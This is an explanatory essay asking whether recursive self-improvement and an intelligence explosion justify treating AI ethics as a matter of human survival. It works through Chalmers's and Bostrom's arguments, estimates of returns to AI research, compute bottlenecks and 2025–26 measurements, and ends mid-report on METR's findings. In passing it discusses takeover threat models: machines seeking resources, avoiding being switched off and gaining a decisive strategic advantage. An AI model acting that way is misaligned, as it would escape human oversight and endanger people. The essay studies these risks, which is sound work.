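# Do Rapid Gains in AI Capability Justify Treating AI Ethics as a Question of Human Survival?

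## What the argument claims and how its steps fit together

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Much of the field works on harms that are already happening, such as hiring software that marks down women, police use of face recognition, low pay for workers who label training data, and targeting systems in war. Some writers think the field has a bigger subject. They argue that machines may soon improve so fast that they far surpass human abilities, and that a mistake in designing such machines could kill everyone. They conclude that AI ethics should treat human survival as what is at stake. This conclusion goes well beyond the claim that machines might improve very fast, and the question is whether it follows from that claim.

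For decades, mostly futurists discussed this question. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how, within a few years, the idea of an AI that builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one, went from speculation to something companies openly pursue. The reasoning behind the idea has changed much less.

### From Good to Chalmers

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good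 concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's paper opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building the machine early, which is the reverse of the survival claim discussed here. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good valued the machine at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he granted that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant. By 1998 he had changed his mind. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a short autobiography in which Good suspected that the word "survival"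 in his opening line should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a machine takeover. This reason is political and doesn't depend on how fast a machine can improve itself.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after".

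The last of these premises carries Good's idea. Call the makers of the first AI+ system AI<sub>0</sub>, the system itself AI<sub>1</sub>, and the gap in intelligence between them δ. If each system in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough repetitions lead to AI++. What licenses the "if" is an assumption Chalmers names the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. (Whether they do is a question about growth, and the next section takes it up.)

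Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war that destroys the laboratories. Others are motivational: people could decide that an explosion would be bad and ban the research, or an AI+ could decline to build its own replacement. The definition covers only obstacles to using a capacity, because if it covered every obstacle to an explosion, the conclusion would amount to "it will happen unless something stops it". If each gain in intelligence makes the next gain smaller until progress stops, the systems lack the capacity to go on, and the premise is false. Chalmers calls this a structural obstacle. He admits that resource shortages could count as either a structural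 obstacle or a defeater.

Chalmers adds that the ability that improves itself might be narrow, such as programming. Other abilities, such as doing science, waging war or making peace, may or may not rise with it. An explosion in one ability would mean an explosion in the others only to the extent that they correlate. Chalmers also doesn't settle whether the results would be good or bad, and the possibilities he lists include both a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race.

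### The five steps

Superintelligence is where Chalmers's deduction stops, and by itself it contains nothing about catastrophe, still less about the priorities of a field of ethics. Those need more premises. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attributes the best-known way of supplying them to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers who did much to make AI a survival question. With a last step added to reach AI ethics, the full argument looks like this:

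1. Self-improvement produces a rapid gain in AI capability.
2. The rapid gain produces overwhelming power.
3. The systems' goals would be harmful by default.
4. The result would be an existential catastrophe.
5. The chance of this is high enough to set the priorities of AI ethics.

Step 1 is an empirical prediction about what AI research will yield. A rapid capability gain is a large increase in what AI systems can do over months or a few years, whatever the cause. A company might produce one without any self-improvement by buying ten times as many chips. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve the methods used to produce the next systems, which then improve those methods further. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models, and its successor might find an even cheaper one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement"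 very broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

An intelligence explosion requires more than recursive self-improvement, because the growth it drives must accelerate and continue until machines far exceed humans. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the explosion as a process and recursive self-improvement as its mechanism. If three models in a row each make their successor a little better and the ideas then run out, recursive self-improvement has occurred without an explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) therefore cautions against inferring sustained acceleration from a few good generations.

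Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a chess engine that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which Bostrom calls "fast" only if it takes minutes, hours or days. He uses "recalcitrance" for the amount of design effort that one further unit of improvement requires. If a gain took ten engineers last year and the same gain takes twenty this year, recalcitrance has doubled.

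Step 2 is also empirical, but it depends mostly on facts about the world the machine enters, including its armies, markets, rival machines and security measures. The usual term for overwhelming power is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one actor, human or machine, to impose its will on the whole world. A state that could disable every other state's weapons overnight would have such an advantage.

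Step 3 combines a conceptual claim with an empirical one. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is conceptual. It allows for a mind such as a brilliant planner whose only goal is to compute digits of pi. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The pi machine and a machine built to cure malaria could both use more computers, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. The danger need not involve hatred. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky founded, made this point under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", arguing that people need scarce resources to survive and machines may have other uses for those resources. But "by default" in step 3 is an empirical claim about what developers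 will produce if they take no special care, and no analysis of possible minds can establish that.

Step 4 relies on a definition from Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition includes cases where everyone lives. The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. "Human survival" is therefore a slightly loose name for what is at stake. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which Bostrom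 directed, conceded that "existential risk" is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everybody understands it.

Step 4 is partly conceptual, because it requires defining humanity's potential and what would count as losing it. It is also partly empirical, because the world might recover even after a machine seized power and did terrible damage.

Step 5 is an ethical judgment. It uses a probability, but setting a priority also requires a view about what matters and how to divide limited attention between a possible catastrophe and the people AI systems are harming this year.

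### How much hangs on speed

Each of the first four steps is conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. In an invented example, a person who gives each step a 50% chance, granted the earlier ones, ends up with about a 6% chance that all four hold. A person who gives each step 90% ends up with about 66%. Modest disagreements about single steps can therefore become large disagreements about the whole, even between two people who both find every step "plausible". Whether 6% counts as small depends on step 5.

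A low probability for the whole chain also does not imply a low probability of existential catastrophe from AI, because there are other routes to it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes the danger of misaligned goals from that of accident and misuse, such as someone using AI to help make a new and highly lethal pathogen. Such misuse requires a person with harmful goals and skips step 3. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, whose premises *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out in a table, does involve misaligned machines. But it starts from systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and does not rely on an explosion to produce them.

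The speed of capability gains does not by itself determine how much is at stake. A system could go from mediocre to unmatched at proving theorems in a month and still have neither the means nor any tendency to affect the rest of the world. Existential catastrophes also need not be quick. Bostrom includes among them a type he calls "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared.

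People who agree that AI will improve quickly still disagree about what would follow. Thorstad recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the intelligence explosion to end ageing, hunger and pollution, and that Yudkowsky first set up his institute to make it come sooner. In a 2026 post published by Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems, Favaro and Clark accept that recursive improvement may come but doubt that daily life would change at once, so they accept step 1 without committing to step 2. In a passage that Conitzer quotes, they point out that more intelligence cannot shorten the decades needed to learn a drug's long-term effects, or bring an election forward.

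Conitzer also saw the gap at an event that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI organised in October 2026, where his working group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from patching cybersecurity holes to making sure that the AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. In his view, the participants were discussing the same mechanism but picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, still confined mostly to computers, some imagined machines running factories of robots, and some imagined an intelligence whose reasons no human could follow.

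Speed matters to the argument because it could make other dangers worse. Ord describes several ways this might happen. Capabilities could outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. One misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. Bigger jumps between releases would leave no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, and a few months' lead over a rival could become a winner-take-all position. Each of these makes a bad outcome more likely if something is already wrong with the systems or the people who control them.

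### Three things "about survival" could mean

The conclusion is ambiguous because the existential-stakes framing, which presents AI ethics as concerned with existential catastrophe, has three forms. In the weak form, catastrophe is one topic in the field among others. In the middle form, it is a leading priority, with first claim on money, staff and attention. In the strong form, preventing it is the field's organising aim, so other problems belong to AI ethics to the extent that they bear on survival. The usual rival is the present-harms approach, which centres AI ethics on harms already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and military use. A campaign against wrongful arrests from faulty face recognition is typical of this approach.

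The weak form is easy to defend. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. People concerned with present harms would not have to give anything up for that. Under the middle form they would, so defending it requires comparing how likely the catastrophe is, how much working on it would help, and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere. A 1% chance that justifies a hundred researchers does not by itself justify moving thousands more. The strong form needs a further premise, either that other harms matter chiefly through their effect on survival, or that a field aimed at survival would deal with those harms well enough anyway.

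Suppose an audit finds that a hospital's triage software underrates how ill its black patients are. Under the weak form, the audit counts as AI ethics in its own right, and research on survival continues alongside it. Under the middle form, it still counts as AI ethics but may lose its funding to work on controlling advanced systems. Under the strong form, the patients' treatment is not enough to make the audit AI ethics, and it counts only if it helps show how to control more powerful systems.

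## How self-improvement could speed up, and when it would stall

Chalmers's route to superintelligence depends on his proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its maker is also 10% better at making intelligent machines, and the same is true of each later machine. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to multiply intelligence by a hundred.

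Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. Beyond some point, a 10% gain in one generation might lead to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still improve on its maker, but the total gain from that point would never exceed about 21%. Intelligence and design ability might also be only weakly related, in which case a more intelligent machine could be no better at building successors.

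Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries remained. He adds that Turing had plenty of cleverer contemporaries who would have been far worse at designing a computer. Thorstad seems right, since one good generation is very little evidence about much later ones. Chalmers can still defend a weaker version of the thesis, because it only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which he suggests might mean a hundredfold increase.

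The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes to build. If each took ten years, the hundredfold gain would take almost five centuries, which is too slow to count as much of an explosion. Bostrom's version of the argument includes time.

### Bostrom's equation, worked three ways

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed at which a system improves as a fraction:

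rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is, as before, the effort needed for one further unit of improvement. The equation is close to a definition, so the disputes are about how the two quantities change as the system improves.

Suppose a system's capability *I* starts at 1. People supply one unit of effort throughout, and the system adds effort equal to its own capability, so the total is 1 + *I*. With *R* for recalcitrance, the equation becomes

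d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)/*R*

where *k* is ln 2/18 per month, or about 0.039. (This constant only sets the clock.) Now give *R* three different forms, each equal to 1 at the start, so that capability begins to rise at exactly the same speed in all three cases.

Bostrom himself assumes that recalcitrance equals 1/*I*, so the system gets easier to improve as it gets better. The solution is *I*/(1 + *I*) = e<sup>*kt*</sup>/2. The left side stays below 1 for any finite capability, but the right side reaches 1 at 18 months, so capability becomes infinite then. It doubles after 7.5 months and passes a thousand less than a day before the 18-month point.

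If recalcitrance stays constant, the solution is 1 + *I* = 2e<sup>*kt*</sup>, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance equals *I*, almost all the extra effort that the system contributes goes into overcoming the extra difficulty, so capability rises slowly, by about half a unit a year.

| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*I* | 7.5 months | just under 18 months | infinite at 18 months |
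| constant | 10.5 months | about 13.5 years | exponential |
| *I* | 15.4 months | about 2,100 years | roughly linear |

The slowest first doubling takes about twice as long as the fastest, but the slowest thousandfold gain takes more than 1,400 times as long as the fastest. With the rough measures of capability that exist, someone watching a laboratory through its first doubling would struggle to tell which case they were in. Ord shows more generally that unless we assume growth follows one particular kind of formula, we can't determine from returns over a finite period whether a process will explode. For example, a system whose monthly growth rate went from 10% to 20% to 30% would be accelerating, but that pattern fits a curve that never becomes infinite.

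People who use these models expect them to fit for a while and then break down before any real quantity reaches infinity. Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes one would. The question is how far capability would get before the models break down.

### Returns to software research

Nobody has a good way to measure intelligence, so recent work mostly measures how much useful output a company gets from a given amount of computing power, or "compute". In this work, "software" means roughly everything in AI except the chips, including algorithms, data and code.

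Suppose AI systems can do all of a company's AI research, and the company buys no more chips. A discovery that halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher lets the same chips run two. Better software therefore gives the company more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The returns to research, called *r*, determine which effect is stronger. *r* is the number of times software output doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

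An invented example, which ignores the effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work, shows why 1 is the threshold. Suppose the first doubling of software takes 12 months. At *r* = 1, each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before, but the staff also doubles each time, so every doubling takes 12 months. At *r* = 2, each doubling requires only about 1.4 times as much research as the last, so the next three take about 8.5 months, 6 months and a little over 4 months. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much research as the last, so the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take a little over three years at *r* = 2, ten years at *r* = 1 and more than a thousand years at *r* = 0.5.

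Values of *r* near the threshold make only a moderate difference over the first thousandfold increase. Those ten doublings take about 6 years at *r* = 1.2, where growth speeds up, and about 21 years at *r* = 0.83, where it slows.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the threshold from a standard equation in growth economics. If *A* is the quality of software and *E* is research effort, then

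d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much additional researchers add when they work in parallel. When AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. That rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

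They also work out what recent estimates would imply. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, software progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. This calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists normally cap λ at 1, because researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping *r* unchanged makes little difference, since the tenfold speed-up would then take nearly two years. The result depends much more on the assumption that *r* stays constant and nothing else limits progress.

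### What the estimates of *r* are worth

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software in a field has improved with how fast research input has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories a little under 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates is 1.07. In estimating efficiency, he gives most weight to the fall in the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

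Other researchers used other fields. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess, among other software, in 2024. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the doubling times of software in several domains with the growth of inputs, and argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden followed this up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which also models the initial jump from automating research and how far software is from its limits. Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli collects the results:

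| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several domains | none listed | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

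Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Even a single study can be read in different ways. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, takes Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho to have found returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, though their figure for chess is below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the Erdil study the most detailed on the question and concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth, though the evidence isn't conclusive, which still seems a fair summary.

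The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they leave out some ways the whole method could be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that software improved during years when compute was growing very fast. Some of the improvements only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. If compute stopped growing, *r* would be lower than the historical figures suggest. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make *r* higher. The measures of research input are crude too. Ho and Whitfill, for example, counted the people who had published papers in a field.

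Tadepalli's more basic complaint is that the usual model adds all research effort into a single total. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires efficiency to improve fast enough to keep enlarging the automated workforce. It also requires the share of research tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't hold up progress. Neither can make up for the other, because efficiency alone would leave a huge AI workforce waiting for a few people to finish their part, while wider ability alone would spread a fixed workforce over more and more tasks.

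When he draws the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover only published values. More usefully, he finds that efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of draws, and that its rate of progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

### Whether experiments would run short of compute

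These estimates mostly count researchers and ignore the chips needed to run the many experiments their work requires. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but the same chips as last year, the researchers might have to wait a long time to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If it is above 1, a laboratory that is short of compute can compensate by adding researchers, who might choose their experiments better or run smaller ones. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much additional researchers can achieve.

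Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how far the companies shifted towards using more compute per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. They then tried a version of the model based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive. This version produced an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding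 experiments contributes nothing.

Neither number is very reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the large-experiment version, this means assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

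Their theoretical result is more solid. If compute and labour are complements, software research can set off an explosion only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. So a real shortage of compute for experiments would stop a purely software-driven explosion, whatever the value of *r*. Tadepalli's 49% comes from a model that leaves out this kind of shortage.

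More efficient algorithms don't obviously solve the problem. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more powerful model with the same chips, and experiments then have to scale up to match that model. Learning more from small experiments would help, provided that AI researchers kept improving at it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) centers its forecast on a similar idea called research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. Depending on which effect is stronger, runs of the model range from a takeoff lasting months to an explosion that stalls until more compute is available. Some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the range is more informative than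 any single run.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the claim that general intelligence will keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. (Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a finite date.) This claim is stronger than what most of these models imply, and he raises five objections to it.

Thorstad calls growth like this extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before we look at the evidence, so the evidence for it has to be very strong. As a caution, he cites a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. More recent projections have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

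However, the claim no longer rests only on hopeful extrapolation. It now has a specific mechanism, which would accelerate progress at *r* = 1.2 and fade at *r* = 0.8, and published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. With the best guesses around 1, acceleration doesn't look extraordinary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence, so AI researchers don't seem to consider it extraordinary either. This answers Thorstad's objection for a limited period of acceleration. It gives much less support to the claim that acceleration would continue across many orders of magnitude, because no data come from anywhere near that range.

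**Ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 even though research productivity fell eighteen-fold, but only because companies put in far more people and money. Thorstad says using machines as researchers wouldn't change this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

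Even if all of that is true, *r* can still be greater than 1, because the equation already accounts for falling productivity through β. The drug industry didn't have a research staff that doubled whenever its output did. Thorstad knows that many models of explosive growth include diminishing returns, but he argues that even a modest rate of decline becomes severe when it compounds over many cycles. The objection therefore depends on how large *r* is and how long it stays above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but they don't know how much progress would come first.

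**Bottlenecks.** If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time became instant and the rest couldn't speed up, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad thinks it unlikely that every part of AI development could speed up together, especially the parts that involve mines, factories and power stations.

The objection that each round of self-improvement takes time is the one taken most seriously in the newer literature, and it does rule out the most extreme scenarios. Ord's analysis centres on generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In an old toy model, computing speed doubles after two years of research, and the researchers themselves run on the computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This only happens because the time per round shrinks towards zero. If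 a round has a minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain per round. Some parts of AI research do take time, including training runs that can last three months or more.

But a minimum generation time still permits very fast growth. If each generation took three months and doubled capability, a thousandfold gain would take two and a half years. The unautomated tenth may not stay a tenth, either. If it shrinks to a hundredth, the possible speed-up grows from ten to a hundred, and Tadepalli's estimates suggest that the human share of research tasks is probably shrinking fast enough. (What companies have measured of their own acceleration belongs with the evidence on speed.)

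Luuk (2026) gives the bottleneck objection a new form in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In his simulations, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, and intelligence helps it choose which one to test next but doesn't shorten the test. An agent that always chooses well is therefore at most ten times as fast as one that chooses well a tenth of the time. When each test took 100 units of time, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units to finish, compared with 9.4 when each test took one unit. The cap on the advantage follows from the set-up, since no agent in the simulation can invent a quicker test or use reasoning to skip one. The contrast between slow and fast tests is still relevant. Luuk says the constraint is weaker in purely digital work, and much of AI research is digital. His argument is therefore a better reason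 to doubt that machines would rapidly master biology or manufacturing than to doubt that they would rapidly improve at AI research.

Growth in computing power must eventually hit physical and financial limits. Circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them, the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Self-improvement does have limits, but the argument for an explosion only needs them to be far above human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit a ceiling on intelligence. Thorstad's examples are also nearly all about hardware, while the software version of the argument assumes hardware stays fixed. These points don't show that an explosion would continue all the way to the limits of physics. Ord suggests it might stop sooner, for example at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks,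 or because of gaps in the available training data. The system that starts the process might also have weaknesses that its successors inherit.

**Capability grows more slowly than its inputs.** Thorstad cites a review by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each domain, compute grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best circuits have 33 million times as many transistors as they did fifty years ago, but few people would say that computers are 33 million times as intelligent.

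Ord replies that whether progress is linear depends on the units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and neither description is more correct. This weakens Thorstad's evidence considerably, but it doesn't help his opponents show that progress is exponential, because they can't just pick the scale that makes it look that way. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it.

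### Did Bostrom misread Moore's law?

Whether Thorstad's most pointed criticism of Bostrom succeeds also depends on the choice of scale. To justify assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, Bostrom asks us to suppose that systems double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. He says this is roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. If capacity doubles at that rate while effort stays flat, the effort needed for each added unit of capacity does fall as 1/*I*. Thorstad objects that effort rose eighteen-fold and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

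The point about effort is historically correct, but it weakens the case for a speed-up less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. By the end, a doubling took eighteen times as much effort but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor had fallen more than 100,000-fold. If capability means hardware capacity, recalcitrance was still falling steeply, only slightly more slowly than 1/*I*. In the worked example, any recalcitrance that falls as a power of *I* still produces infinite growth on a finite date.

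The argument therefore depends on Thorstad's other point. If intelligence rises by the same amount each time hardware doubles, then the last step took eighteen times as much effort as the first, recalcitrance was rising, and the result looks like the 2,100-year case or worse. But the chess ratings can't establish that intelligence grows in these equal steps, just as Moore's law can't establish Bostrom's assumption that it grows in proportion to capacity.

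### Whether a short burst would be enough

Most replies to Thorstad abandon the claim that growth would be endless. That may not matter much, because Chalmers's target was a hundredfold increase, and Thorstad himself quotes advocates who ask for at least two to three orders of magnitude above human level. If growth accelerated for a few years, produced a thousandfold increase and then levelled off, the first step of the survival argument would still hold. Ord thinks a roughly similar path is plausible, in which growth speeds up as machines take over the research, settles into a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally flattens.

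Objections about the long run are much weaker against a short burst of progress. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even an *r* of 0.83, the discouraging figure from chess, would give a thousandfold gain in about two decades in the example above, if *r* stayed at that level and compute for experiments didn't run short.

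Part of the burst might not require any feedback. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

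But a thousandfold gain in efficiency means a thousand times as many workers of the same quality, so the result would be 20 million competent researchers rather than one mind of an unfamiliar kind. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, because the workers could also try to make their successors more intelligent. *r* was designed to avoid the question of whether they would succeed. The case for a burst of research labour is therefore considerably stronger than the case for a burst that ends in superintelligence, and anyone who argues that the burst would lead to overwhelming power has to say which of the two they mean.

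## What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show about speed

Most models of an explosion start with AI systems that can do all of a company's research. No company had such systems by December 2026, but researchers at the leading companies were using AI agents every day, and several groups tried to measure what difference the agents made. Their results bear on three claims that the argument for an explosion requires: that AI is improving faster than it used to, that AI's own contribution to research is the reason, and that this contribution will keep growing as the systems improve. The first two could be true without the third if, for example, better tools doubled a company's pace once and it then stayed at that pace for years.

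### Whether progress has sped up

A single benchmark is a poor measure of changes in the pace of progress, because it stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 150. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised another common measure, the "time horizon". If a model completes half of the software tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

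Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares these two measures with an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then added a data point and repeated the test.

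Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines predicted those three best, one for "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But some curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

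WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies haven't concentrated on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This suits those subjects to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

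The Epoch study found a change in pace that began in 2024. Anthropic's came later, according to METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

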